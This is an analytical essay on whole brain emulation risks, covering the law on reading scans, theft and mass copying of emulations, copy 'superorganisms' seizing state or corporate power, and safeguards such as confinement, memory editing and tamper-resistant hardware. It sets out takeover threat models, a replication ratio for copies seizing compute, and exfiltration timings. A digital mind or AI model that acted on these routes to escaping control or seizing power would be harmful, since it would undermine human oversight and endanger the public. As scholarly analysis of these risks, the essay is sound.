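Existing law mostly protects the living, but the most developed scanning methods would kill the donor, so most donors would have the weaker protection the law gives the dead.

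Courts have already ruled on reading the brains of living suspects. Scientific American's *Preserving the Right to Cognitive Liberty* describes a 2008 case in which an Indian court convicted a woman of murder based on a brain scan that the judge said showed "experiential knowledge" of the crime. In 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* that forcing people to take such tests violates the constitutional protection against self-incrimination.

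In the United States, the Fifth Amendment allows people to refuse to testify against themselves, but it does not cover physical evidence. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court let police take a blood sample from a suspect who objected. No court has had to decide whether a living donor's stored scan is physical evidence. Prosecutors could argue that it is, like blood, and the defence could reply that a decoded memory is much closer to testimony.

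Whether a copy could refuse to answer questions would also depend on its legal status. If a court treated the copy as a record, the copy would have no right to silence, but if the court treated it as the donor, the donor's right might cover its answers. Recognising the copy as a separate person could leave the donor worse off, because prosecutors might then call it as a witness, and the Fifth Amendment doesn't let people refuse to incriminate somebody else. The copy could still refuse if its answers might lead to its own prosecution, but that would depend on whether the law held it responsible for what the donor did before the scan.

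Protection against self-incrimination also does little for someone whose knowledge is dangerous but not incriminating, such as a weapons designer who has committed no crime. Even when an answer would be incriminating, American prosecutors can compel it by granting the witness immunity.

Legislators have begun to extend privacy law to brain data, but mostly to address consumer devices. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. Both define it as information from measuring the *activity* of the nervous system, so a scan of preserved tissue may fall outside the definition, though recordings from the living donor would probably qualify.

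A dead donor has even fewer protections. The European Union's data protection regulation does not apply to the dead, although member states can make their own rules. A dead person cannot be prosecuted, so the right against self-incrimination no longer serves a purpose. But some legal protections for secrets survive death. In *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that what clients tell their lawyers in confidence generally stays confidential after the client dies. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise be less frank with their lawyers, and a legislature could give a similar reason for protecting scans.

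The bioethicist Marcello Ienca, writing in Scientific American, describes a proposed right to mental privacy that would protect people's brain data from unauthorised collection and intrusion. This right would apply fairly well to reading a brain scan if it continued after death. Observer Research Foundation's *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026) argues that such rights focus on individuals and do not fully address the large-scale use of neural data. It also warns that someone could collect neural data now and decode it once the methods improve. The same applies to a preserved brain, which might be stored for most of a century before anyone could read it, so consent given today would have to cover methods that nobody can yet describe.

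## Theft, mass copying and the seizure of power

A stolen emulation could be worth more than the secrets in it. Anyone with the file and enough computers could run as many copies of the person as the computers allowed and put them to work. A government might want such copies as police officers, a company as staff, and an ambitious donor as followers. The cost of running even one copy would hold them all back at first, but that protection would last only while computers were expensive and emulations were large.

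### Why computer security matters so much

The main paper on these risks is *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014). Peter Eckersley worked on computer security at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and Sandberg had co-written the 2008 roadmap. They argue that the danger depends closely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

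An emulation with more processing time can make more copies of itself. Eckersley and Sandberg think the technology would be comparatively safe if computer owners can keep control of their machines, so that emulations have to buy or rent their processing time. If processing time is easy to steal, a hostile group could grow by breaking into other people's computers, and emulation would be more likely to destabilise relations between countries.

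A simple ratio, which is not from their paper, shows how much could turn on this. Suppose one copy needs $C$ chips to run and captures $S$ chips, on average, before defenders shut it down:

$$R = \frac{S}{C}$$

As with an infectious disease, the group grows if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. An emulation that needs 20,000 chips and captures 1,000 has an $R$ of 0.05, so it soon disappears. If better software cuts the requirement to 500 chips, $R$ rises to 2, and one copy becomes about a thousand after ten rounds, even though its hacking skills have not improved.

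Eckersley did not think the computers of the time were secure enough. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015*, he sided with researchers who believe engineers will have to rebuild hardware from the ground up. Most chips leak information through their timing, power use and radio emissions. Modern computers also contain smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s that nobody has thoroughly re-engineered to resist modern attacks.

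The attacker could be an AI. AI built from scratch will probably be far more capable by the time anyone emulates a person. A contributor to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum, says a highly capable AI might find it easy to hack or enslave an emulated person. The same contributor finds one of Eckersley and Sandberg's scenarios, "The Attacker Always Wins", especially disturbing.

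#### Open or secret research

Security also affects whether researchers should publish their work. Eckersley and Sandberg think that openness makes emulation safer if computers are secure, probably because many groups could then run emulations on their own machines and none would have a monopoly. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, because anyone able to steal processing time would also have the software to run emulated people on it.

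They tentatively favour open research and open-source software because they see some reason to think computers can be made secure. Eckersley's remarks a year later suggest that this advice holds only if someone has already built such computers. He thought AI developers had more incentive to be first than to work on security. A project could also publish its software and methods without releasing the donors' scans.

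### How hard an emulation would be to steal

Sandberg has warned that people could copy digital minds illegally and bootleg them, according to Gizmodo's report of a talk. For an early emulation this would be slow. Suppose that its saved state takes up 4 petabytes, in line with the earlier memory estimates, and that the thief has a connection of 10 gigabits a second:

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes} \times 8}{10^{10} \text{ bits per second}} = 3.2 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 37 \text{ days}$$

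The slow transfer gives a watchful operator plenty of time to notice the theft. But the thief loses little by waiting, because a saved state does not change during the transfer. An insider could avoid the network by copying the 4 petabytes onto about 134 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which would fit in a small van.

The thief would then need a large data centre. Renting tens of thousands of chips costs around $1 million a day, so a criminal gang might be able to afford only a day or two. That could be enough time to question the copy but not to get much work out of it. A government with its own data centres could keep the copy running for as long as it liked.

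Neither obstacle helps if the attackers run the file on the owner's machines. A group that controlled the data centre would have both the emulation and the chips to run it. The 37 days therefore protect against someone who can read the files but cannot take over the computers.

Compression would wear the protection away. The next table shows how transfer times would fall for smaller files, with a faster connection for comparison.

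| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 400 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full saved state | 4 petabytes | 37 days | 22 hours |
| Compressed tenfold | 400 terabytes | 3.7 days | 2.2 hours |
| Compressed a hundredfold | 40 terabytes | 9 hours | 13 minutes |
| Distilled emulation the size of GPT-3 | 350 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 7 seconds |

Nobody knows how far an emulation can be compressed without losing the person. Some compression should be easy, though, because a thief needs the emulation to be small only while moving it and can expand it afterwards.

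The need for a data centre would probably last longer. Going from 20,000 chips to a single server with eight takes about 11 halvings. If better chips and software halved the number of chips needed every two years, the protection would last about 23 years, or about 11 if the number halved every year. A good distilled emulation could end that protection much sooner, since one the size of GPT-3 would fit in the memory of five H100s. It might lack memories that nobody had thought to ask about, but it might still be useful to a thief who wanted a skilled worker.

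A thief could also steal a file and run it decades later. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, considers it very likely that computers will be able to store an emulation many years before they can run one. If so, scans would need protection from the day they were made, when they might still seem harmless.

### Why the order of discoveries matters

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. As a rough estimate, the 20,000 H100s needed for one emulation would cost $500 million today, at about $25,000 each. If that cost halved every two years, it would fall to $1 million after 18 years and about $15,000 after 30. A breakthrough now would therefore give a rich government only a handful of emulated people, but in 30 years it could give the government an army of them.

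Sandberg explores this by simulating 100,000 possible futures. In each one, emulation arrives only once computers, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, so the slowest of the three sets the date. Among the futures in which emulation arrives, the median date is 2064. Sandberg also calculates how many emulations $1 million would pay to run on that date. The table compares the results with Hanson's (2016) descriptions of the same three cases in *The Age of Em*.

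| Last to be ready | Share of Sandberg's scenarios | Emulations per $1 million at the start | Hanson's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 56% | 0.001 to 1 | Anticipated and broad |
| Scanning | 8% | Often up to 1,000, sometimes billions | Anticipated and narrow |
| Neuroscience | 35% | Often up to 1,000, sometimes billions | Unanticipated and narrow |

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, people get years of warning, because researchers can already emulate small animals and are waiting for computers powerful enough to emulate a human. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough can arrive suddenly in a field that most people had written off, when computers are already powerful enough. The percentages deserve little weight, because the inputs are largely Sandberg's own guesses and a different set of data on computing power gives a 51% chance that neuroscience comes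 last and only a 32% chance that computers do.

Developments since 2014 point towards the more dangerous cases. Computers have improved quickly while brain data have lagged, and AI companies are buying enormous numbers of chips. Anyone who emulated a human in the 2040s would have far more hardware available than Eckersley and Sandberg had reason to expect.

They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If scanning comes last, a few brains may serve as templates for nearly all emulations, as Sandberg notes in discussing his model. If many scans are already in storage when the last scientific problem is solved, hundreds of different people could be emulated at once, and no single donor's copies would dominate.

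Hanson recommends speeding up the modelling of cells, which seems to conflict with this. If the cell models come last, the change takes the world by surprise. Both goals are compatible if scanning comes first, cell models second and computers last, but nobody is in a position to hold back computers. The remaining choice is between finishing the scanning last, which gives better warning, and finishing the cell models last, which gives a more varied population of emulations. Storing scans early also gives thieves longer to steal them.

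### One person as an organisation

People who want power usually need help from others, who have their own interests. Shulman argued in 2010 that emulation could remove this obstacle. Copies that all share one person's aims, and are willing to be deleted to further those aims, could act as a single organisation, which Shulman calls a superorganism.

The operators would first test a saved emulation in staged situations and inspect its software directly until they were sure of its loyalties. They could then make any number of copies with the same loyalties and replace each one with a fresh copy after a short period of work, before its views had time to change.

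People might not accept deletion on these terms. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. But the traveller has a successor, whereas a deleted copy would leave behind only "siblings" that had split off earlier. Other motives might work better. A soldier willing to die for her country might do so any number of times, as long as another copy could take up her life afterwards.

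Shulman gives the example of two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could wipe out the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. That loss would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism might regard it as no worse than its routine deletions, as long as it could build new computers to run replacement copies. If its numbers doubled every month, it would be back to full strength in under four months.

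#### Hanson's objections

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replies that sharing values has significant drawbacks and that the benefits are smaller than they look. Animals and firms share values on a small scale, but nations do this much less. Copies that adapt to different jobs become better at them, but it may be impossible to merge what they have learned. A superorganism that keeps restarting from one template loses much of this specialisation.

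Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains from cooperation. A copy could agree, before it is made, to the resources it will receive and the conditions under which its life will end. He expects emulated organisations to be at most somewhat larger than human ones, and to come nowhere near running the world.

This is a strong reply to the claim that superorganisms would win in the marketplace, but a weaker reply to the claim that they could seize power, because a coup does not need an efficient economy. The copies would only have to stay loyal for a few weeks and do a narrow job that the original already knew. Contracts and property rights also work only if someone can enforce them, which brings back the problem of stolen processing time.

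A reader commenting on Hanson's post points out, however, that copies of a selfish person or a psychopath have no reason to sacrifice themselves for one another, because each puts itself first. If the donor wants to be a dictator, so does every copy. A devoted believer in a cause may therefore be a more dangerous donor than someone who is merely ruthless.

### An economy of copies

*The Age of Em* describes what might happen if nobody seized power and emulated workers competed for jobs. Hanson, who calls them "ems", expects most of them to be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work. The copies of one person form a clan, which trains its members and is legally liable for what they do. Most workers at any moment are "spurs", copies made for a task of a few hours, after which they end or retire to a much slower speed. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson expects spurs to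 see this as deciding what they want to remember rather than whether to die.

In this economy people fear "mind theft" more than the death of a single copy. A thief could torture or enslave the stolen copy or expose its secrets, and the clan would lose its investment in training. Some emulations let anybody copy them, but most work hard to prevent it and have to be careful even when they travel by electronic transfer.

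Hanson argues that slavery would bring little profit. Once about a thousand people have been scanned and compete for the same work, wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the hardware cost. An owner has to pay for the hardware anyway, so refusing to pay the worker would save little.

The argument does not apply to the early years, when one emulated expert might have no competitors and the owner could keep everything the expert earned, or to an owner who wants obedience more than money. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), points out that humans would initially control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. He expects most people to feel little sympathy for emulations and most emulations to be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

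Hanson's assumptions of slow AI progress and very fast emulations no longer look realistic, but the argument about copying does not depend on either of them.

Eckersley was less worried about theft from such a society than about how it might change. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, he warned that competition might select for aggression, or for efficiency, which would give a world of "all work and no play". Emulations that reproduced as much as possible could come to own everything without violence. For example, a lineage that begins as 1% of the population and grows 10% a month faster than the others would become the majority in about four years.

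### Who could take power with copies

#### A state

A government could use Shulman's method to staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal officer. Dictators today depend on many people who may refuse an order, defect or demand a share of power. Copies that the government had tested and kept resetting would be much less likely to do so. In Shulman's extreme case, the state has one watcher for each of the other residents, which could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian regime.

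The hardware for mass surveillance by emulated officers is a long way off. If each officer needs 20,000 chips, assigning one to each of ten million people would take 200 billion chips. On the sceptical memo's projection for the end of 2027, a government that seized a tenth of the world's AI chips could run about 500 officers. That is enough for a planning staff or a secret intelligence unit, but not for a police state. A ruler who wanted millions of watchers would do better with ordinary AI, which can already read messages and watch cameras at a tiny fraction of the cost. Emulated officers would matter in the few posts where the ruler trusted a particular person but not a machine.

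Hanson also expects strong central rule to be more feasible in a world of emulations. Leaders could run faster than their subordinates and put short-lived copies of themselves in the posts that require the most trust. Two rival copies could inspect a secret inside a sealed "safe" that released only a single yes-or-no answer, which might reassure suspicious citizens.

However, identical officers would have the same weaknesses. Eckersley noted in the August conversation that a uniform security system can be very hard to break into, but that one successful break-in compromises all of it. Similarly, a lie, a bribe or an argument that won over one copy would probably win over the rest, and an enemy who had stolen a copy could practise on it first.

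Relations between states could become less stable too. Eckersley worried that groups of emulations with reason to fear each other would have an incentive to attack first, and that the fighting could escalate unexpectedly. Fast growth makes this worse. If both sides double in size every month, a three-month head start makes one side eight times as large as the other, so the side behind may think it has to strike soon or not at all. The Observer Research Foundation adds that with identical minds in many places, it would be hard to tell who had made a decision, and that faster decisions would leave less time to find out.

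Copies could also help keep the peace. Shulman imagines two hostile countries enforcing a treaty with joint inspection teams of copies from each side. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and after each inspection their operators would return them to an earlier saved state, so they could report a violation but carry no other secrets home. The scheme works only if both countries trust the computers the inspectors run on.

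#### A company

A company would be under pressure to use copies even if its managers disliked the idea. Shulman expects competition to push wages down towards the cost of hardware, where a small gain in productivity would determine which companies survive. Software firms can tolerate some piracy, but emulated labour would be a much larger share of business costs, so companies would be far more tempted to steal a rival's best worker. Loyal staff who refused to be copied without permission would be valuable for that reason alone.

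National rules might not hold. Shulman argues that a country that banned self-sacrificing copies could fall behind one that allowed them, and then drop the ban or lose the power to defend it. Hanson agrees that a worldwide limit on copying would require strong surveillance and be hard to manage.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, emulations would extend the lead of whichever group was ahead in developing them, perhaps enough for that group to build advanced AI with little outside interference. People who trust the group might welcome this, since it would have time to be careful. But if the group were a company, a few executives would be making decisions for everybody.

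#### The donor

Eckersley's first worry in the May conversation was that people with dangerous personalities, including sociopaths, might gain power by becoming emulations. Money alone does not give a person much power today, because a billionaire who leads badly will probably build a bad organisation. Someone who controlled their own emulation could spend the money on copies of themselves, who would already share a goal and need little managing. Eckersley suggested that a thousand times the resources could then give them a thousand times the capacity.

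That probably overstates what the copies could do. A thousand copies of one person have the same knowledge and the same blind spots, and if the donor is selfish, they would compete to be in charge. Organisations also need accountants and engineers as well as leaders. But a donor could hire those specialists and keep the copies for the jobs in which betrayal would matter most, much as kings relied on their relatives.

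### The case that emulations would not be violent

Wong (2024), writing for Carboncopies, an organisation that works towards emulation, argues in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity* that emulations will almost certainly not take over or destroy the world. In Wong's view, an emulated person would have an ordinary human mind, and few people could stay angry enough to plot for centuries when they could be doing something more enjoyable. A hundred clones of someone who does not understand nuclear physics would not understand it either. Anybody who ran a huge number of copies, or one very fast one, would "light up like a beacon" because of the electricity and hardware involved.

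Wong is right that copying does not make anyone cleverer and that most people are not murderous, but the point about boredom is weaker. At five times human speed, a plot that needs five years of thinking takes one calendar year, and plenty of people have had the patience for that. An operator could also restore a saved state from a day when the person was angry and rested, so the motivation would never fade.

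Electricity use would expose an amateur but is unlikely to expose a large organisation. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them need about 14 megawatts. That would be conspicuous in a warehouse, but Colossus has five times as many chips, so one emulation would be a modest part of its load. Wong anticipates this objection and says that authorities constantly monitor the few very large data centres. But monitoring electricity use shows how hard the chips are working, not whether they are running an emulation or a chatbot.

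The larger problem is that Wong considers only a rogue emulation acting against society, and relies on the justice system to stop it. If a government makes the copies, the justice system may be on the copies' side, and a company that runs copies in its own data centre does not need to hide their electricity use from the data centre's owner. Wong also expects early emulation to be open-source and closely watched by experts, but by Eckersley and Sandberg's argument, this is reassuring only if computers are secure. The conclusion about large-scale violence is probably correct for the first decade or so, when there might be a few hundred expensive emulations in the world, but Wong's near-certainty is not justified for a world in which one emulation fits on a single server.

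## Safeguards, and what they would do to the emulated person

If an emulation is a person, most ways of keeping dangerous knowledge inside it would wrong that person. An operator could confine the emulation, read its messages or delete its memories, and a living scientist who had done nothing wrong could object to all three. Encryption and copy-resistant hardware would protect both the secret and the person, but nobody can yet run an emulation that way at an acceptable cost.

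### Whether there is anybody to harm

Many philosophers expect a faithful emulation to be conscious, partly because of a thought experiment by David Chalmers. In it, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time, each with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, until the whole brain is electronic. The person therefore behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that colours look as bright as ever.

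If the electronic brain has no experience, the experience must have disappeared at some point during the operation. It may have vanished all at once, which would mean that a single neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none. Or it may have faded, so that at some stage the person sincerely reported vivid colours and reasoned well but was wrong about nearly everything they felt. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that the experience probably remains. *Which Computations Do I Care About?* adds that someone who had the operation while unconscious could not tell on waking which kind of neurons they had.

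People who hold the biological theory of consciousness can accept that experience would fade, since chips might reproduce a brain's signals without it. The thought experiment also involves chips wired like neurons, whereas an emulation would be software on ordinary processors. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, mention theories, such as integrated information theory, that arguably allow machine consciousness only in unconventional computers. They think the case for such theories is weak but don't rule them out.

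Asking an emulation whether it is conscious would not settle the question, because a faithful copy of someone who says yes will also say yes, whether or not it feels anything. Anders Sandberg, however, told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that an emulated human who could answer the question "Do you feel conscious?" would at last give philosophers relevant information.

Sandberg advises erring on the side of caution. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for emulated animals. In a talk covered by io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he suggested assuming that an emulated system could have the same mental processes as the original, so an emulated mouse should get virtual painkillers. He told Live Science that it is better to assume that emulated people feel and deserve rights, even if we doubt it.

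As a rough estimate, Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give an emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests matter about as much as a human's. Even a 1% chance matters when operators make many copies. If a team deletes 300 copies, with a 1% chance that all of them are people and a 99% chance that none are, the expected number of deaths is three.

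An organisation that holds a dangerous emulation would have a motive to decide that it doesn't matter morally. In a 2015 blog post, *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, Sandberg warns that simulations are less trouble for an institution if they don't matter morally, and that once people have classed something that way, many will be motivated not to change their minds.

### Why safety and good treatment pull apart

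Bradley and Saad argue that the usual methods of making an AI safe would be serious wrongs if the AI were a person. Their example is Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds in 2080. The company tricks her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she does. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment wrongs her. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds until somebody finds a way to make them safe without wronging them, which they don't claim is impossible.

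The company makes Emma by averaging the scans of thousands of volunteers, and she needs millions of subjective years of correction before she can think coherently. An emulation of a particular scientist would start with an adult's mind and values, so much of that correction would be unnecessary. But if somebody held or edited the scientist because of what she knew, four of the ten wrongs would recur: destruction, brainwashing, surveillance and confinement.

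A company might defend deleting copies as self-defence. Bradley and Saad compare this to assassinating innocent scientists because someone could misuse their abilities. They add that the company can hardly plead self-defence when it created the danger. Keeping a backup of every copy would avoid some of the killing, but the company would have to store the backups for ever. If the copies held dangerous knowledge, each backup would also be another file that someone could steal.

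The company might instead give Emma a pleasant virtual world, but she could still object to being confined when she had done nothing wrong. Editing her until she was happy to be watched would not help either, because the editing that produced her consent would itself have required her consent. A good life later might make up for some of what she suffered, but it would not help the copies that the company had already deleted.

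The most serious reply is that the alternative is worse. A company could say that if it treated Emma well, a less scrupulous rival would win the race. Bradley and Saad answer that this reasoning creates the race it fears, since every company could use it. Their answer works well against a company hoping to sell office workers, but less well against a government holding someone who knows how to start a pandemic, because that danger would exist even without a rival. They allow that mistreatment could be justified in principle, but they set a very high bar, pointing to the many atrocities people have committed for the good of their own group.

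### Choosing the donor

Selecting donors carefully would reduce the chance of an emulation that wanted to do harm. *Uploading Brain into Computer* proposes a process modelled partly on the selection of the first American astronauts. Volunteers would answer a worldwide call, take personality tests that are deliberately a little tedious to put off the half-hearted, and then have a long stay with the research team. Candidates should be aged 21 to 65, compassionate, content with their lives and not very interested in power. The paper excludes people with brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime, as well as the research staff and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

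The paper does not list dangerous knowledge as a reason to exclude a donor. Its preferred first donors are AI safety researchers, who would know a good deal about how AI systems fail. A project worried about information hazards would have to add its own questions about what candidates had worked on. Even if a donor had good character, a thief could question a stolen copy until it revealed dangerous information.

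The emulated person loses little from this safeguard, because the choice comes before that person exists, but the donor loses much more. According to the paper, the donor would have no privacy left. It suggests asking close relatives for their consent as well, since the scan would also expose their dealings with the donor. Colleagues have a similar claim, because a weapons designer's memory holds the secrets of other designers, who did not volunteer.

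The donor may also misjudge what they are agreeing to. One scientist quoted by the McGovern Institute worries that people could give up their health or agency for a digital model that is not really them. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, adds that the facts about identity may still change. Before genetics, there was arguably no real difference between being a child's father and acting as one. DNA then supplied a further fact that many people cared about. A future theory of consciousness might supply a similar fact about emulations.

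*Uploading Brain into Computer* also asks whether an emulation has to honour a contract that it did not itself sign. Unlike Emma, the emulation would remember signing it, and presumably why. But volunteers in medical trials can change their minds, and the emulation would have a strong claim to the same right.

### Removing memories

A team could in principle delete the dangerous knowledge and leave the rest of the person alone, but this would be difficult because a brain probably spreads each memory over many synapses and uses each synapse for many memories. In a simple version of the model networks that Goldt and colleagues studied, each memory adds a positive or negative term of the same size to every connection, so every connection holds part of every memory. Suppose the network holds 25 memories, one of them dangerous, and an editor cuts every connection whose total has the same sign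 as the dangerous memory's term. This would remove about 58% of all connections, and the other 24 memories would also lose about 58% of their strength.

An editor who knows the secret's pattern can erase it more cleanly by subtracting its term from every connection, which leaves the other memories untouched. But the editor would first have to find the memory, which nobody can do in a brain. A team that could do this would have much of what it needs to read secrets from other people's scans. Precise erasure would therefore probably arrive at the same time as the technology it is supposed to protect against.

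Expertise would be harder to remove than a password. A virologist's knowledge includes papers, failed experiments, hunches and manual skills, much of which she also uses for harmless work. If the editor removed only the dangerous conclusion, she might work it out again from what remained. Erasing her memories of the laboratory might not be enough either, since patients with severe amnesia can keep manual skills they don't remember learning.

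Testing the result would also be awkward, because the examiners would need to know the secret to ask about it and would have to distinguish a person who had forgotten it from one who was pretending. If the team worked by trial and error and one edit in a hundred caused no damage, it would make about 99 damaged people for each success. Sandberg told Live Science that we would have a duty to care for emulations left brain-damaged by flawed scans, and that duty would presumably extend to those damaged by flawed edits.

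Memory removal works much better for anything the emulation learned after the scan. The operator can restart it from a saved state that predates the discovery, which erases the knowledge along with everything else that happened since, including friendships. Hyink (2012), in *In Favor of the Functional Separation of Uploaded Minds*, suspects that most people would rather avoid information that restricts their choices and burdens them with responsibility. An emulation that learned the secret yesterday might therefore gladly agree to lose a day, but losing ten years would be much harder to accept.

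### Confining and monitoring copies

Operators could run the emulation on computers with no outside connection and let only approved people speak to it. This would stop the emulation from publishing what it knew. But an emulated scientist is useful only if some of her work gets out, so someone who understands the subject well enough to recognise a dangerous result has to check it. AI models could probably do much of this checking, though they would catch a complete recipe more easily than a hint that only one particular reader would understand.

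If the operator learned to interpret the emulation's neural activity, the emulated person would also lose the privacy of her thoughts, which no prisoner today has lost.

Ten years of confinement would feel like fifty to an emulation running at five times human speed. According to io9, Sandberg has raised the question of whether emulations have a right to run in real time, so that they can take part in ordinary society. A confined emulation might instead prefer to run slowly. At a tenth of human speed, she would experience fifty years of keeping a secret as five, and if the operator paused her, she would experience no time at all. She would still wake to find most of her friends old or dead. Pausing would not prevent theft either, because a paused emulation is a stored file.

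### Limiting the number of copies

More copies mean more chances for a leak. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, a dozen copies would give an 11% chance of at least one leak, and 300 would give 95%. The true figures would depend on the donor's discretion, which all her copies would share. Hyink recommends a few copies, or at most a dozen, because if one of many roving copies got into serious trouble, the authorities might stop trusting all the others.

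A limit on copies has to count backups, which are as useful to a thief as running copies. But without a backup, a hardware failure would kill the emulated person. Keeping one encrypted backup in a different building would be a sensible compromise.

Refusing to make a copy harms nobody who already exists, whereas deleting one may kill somebody. Kent asks whether living an identical life twice is worth any more than living it once. If it is not, deleting one of two identical copies might be harmless, but only for a moment, because the two would diverge as soon as they had different experiences. A government that wants few copies should therefore control their creation.

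There is a case for limiting emulations even if they carry no dangerous information. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines the prospect of mass-produced minds with very strong claims to resources and influence. If each copy of an emulated person had a vote, one person could win elections by copying herself.

### Encryption and hardware that resists copying

Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but a computer has to decrypt the file to run it, and whoever controls the computer can then copy the person. Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, describes a way around this. The emulation lives in a virtual home that it controls, and a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles the program so that it still runs but nobody can work out what is inside. At each step, a scrambled controller does the following:

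1. It checks its own signature on the encrypted state, to make sure that nobody has altered it.
2. It decrypts the state and runs the person forward on the new input.
3. It encrypts and signs the new state, and releases only what the person chose to say or send.

The owner of the computer never sees the decrypted mind. The emulated person can ignore messages, keep secrets and pause herself for as long as she likes.

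Christiano guesses that full obfuscation would slow a program by a factor of about ten billion. Most of the computation could use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. Christiano would not be surprised if clever methods eventually reduced the overall slowdown to a factor of two. The table applies several of the post's figures to an emulation that normally runs at five times human speed on 20,000 chips, at $40,000 an hour.

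| Slowdown | Where the figure comes from | Time for the person to live one day | Cost of that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No protection | 4.8 hours | $192,000 |
| 2 times | Christiano's hopeful case | 9.6 hours | $384,000 |
| 10 times | Also plausible | 2 days | $1.9 million |
| 1,000 times | High guess for homomorphic encryption | 200 days | $192 million |
| 10,000 times | Also plausible | 5.5 years | $1.9 billion |
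| 10 billion times | Full obfuscation | 5.5 million years | $1.9 quadrillion |

Only the first few rows describe a life anybody could afford. Christiano expects the protection will eventually be cheap enough for some digital people, but probably never for most.

Scrambling alone would not stop an attacker from repeatedly restoring an earlier encrypted state and asking a different question each time. Christiano's remedy is a small tamper-resistant device that signs each input together with a number and then increases the number by one. The emulation refuses any input without the next number in its own sequence. An emulation restored to yesterday's state needs a number that the device has already used and will not issue again, so the attacker can replay yesterday's conversation word for word but can't ask anything new. To make a second copy, the emulation has to approve a second device.

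Another version uses 100 simpler devices, each of which holds two secrets and can reveal only one. Every new input requires a different pattern of choices, so anyone who reruns the same moment with a different question needs a secret that at least one device can no longer reveal. Christiano also sketches a quantum-computer version that would need no trusted manufacturer, and gives it at least an 85% chance of working.

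All of this depends on the hardware working as its maker promises. In *Is Hardware More Secure than Software?*, Zhao and Lie question the common belief that it is, because devices increasingly rely on built-in software. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* notes that attackers have already broken many secure-hardware designs. Any remaining unencrypted scan would also defeat the scheme, so the team would have to destroy the original files. Even then, someone could persuade the emulated person to hand over her own code.

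These measures would do the most to stop thieves, and they are the kindest to the emulated person because they give her control over her own life. But Christiano's design gives the emulation the keys, so an emulated extremist would be as safe from inspection as a conscientious virologist. If the operator held the keys instead, it could monitor the emulation, but the emulation would have no protection from the operator.

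### Copies that share only what they must

An emulated person could keep dangerous knowledge in one copy instead of deleting it. Hyink suggests that the person could split into several copies who live separate lives and share information selectively. If one takes a government post and learns state secrets, the others know nothing worth stealing. In Hyink's example, an emulation investigates a drug cartel and is killed. The cartel will next target a backup that contains the same secrets, but it has no reason to pursue a copy that never had them.

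This works only for secrets learned after the split. Every copy of an emulated bomb designer would know about bombs from the start. Even for new secrets the separation is imperfect, because an interrogator could practise on a copy that doesn't know the secret before approaching the one that does. Sandberg told Live Science that copies would know so much about each other that they would be obvious witnesses in a trial.

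The burden falls on whichever copy accepts the secret. Hyink thinks that copy could take some comfort in knowing others much like it would carry on. That seems reasonable if the copy volunteered, but a copy chosen by lot might not find this comforting.

### Legal personhood

If the law treated emulations as property, an owner could lawfully question, edit or delete one. Legal personhood would make this illegal. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that an AI has the same rights as a human being if the two do not differ in any morally relevant way. Dangerous knowledge is not such a difference, since living scientists have it and keep their rights. An emulation is more dangerous to others because a thief can copy it, but that does not make the emulated person mind being locked up any less.

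Some proposed rights for emulated people would weaken the other safeguards. A list in io9 includes the right to privacy, the right to copy oneself, and full access to one's own source code. An emulated weapons designer with all three could make a thousand copies of herself or transmit herself abroad. A legislature could grant privacy and freedom from editing while requiring a licence to make copies, and human rights already have similar limits.

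Somebody also has to enforce the rights. Chomanski argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) that several competing institutions would protect emulated people better than one central authority. That seems right for most emulations, since they would have nowhere to go if their only protector became abusive. It is less clear for someone with a dangerous secret. If she could move between hosts, more organisations would handle her file, and the secret would be only as secure as the least careful of them kept it.

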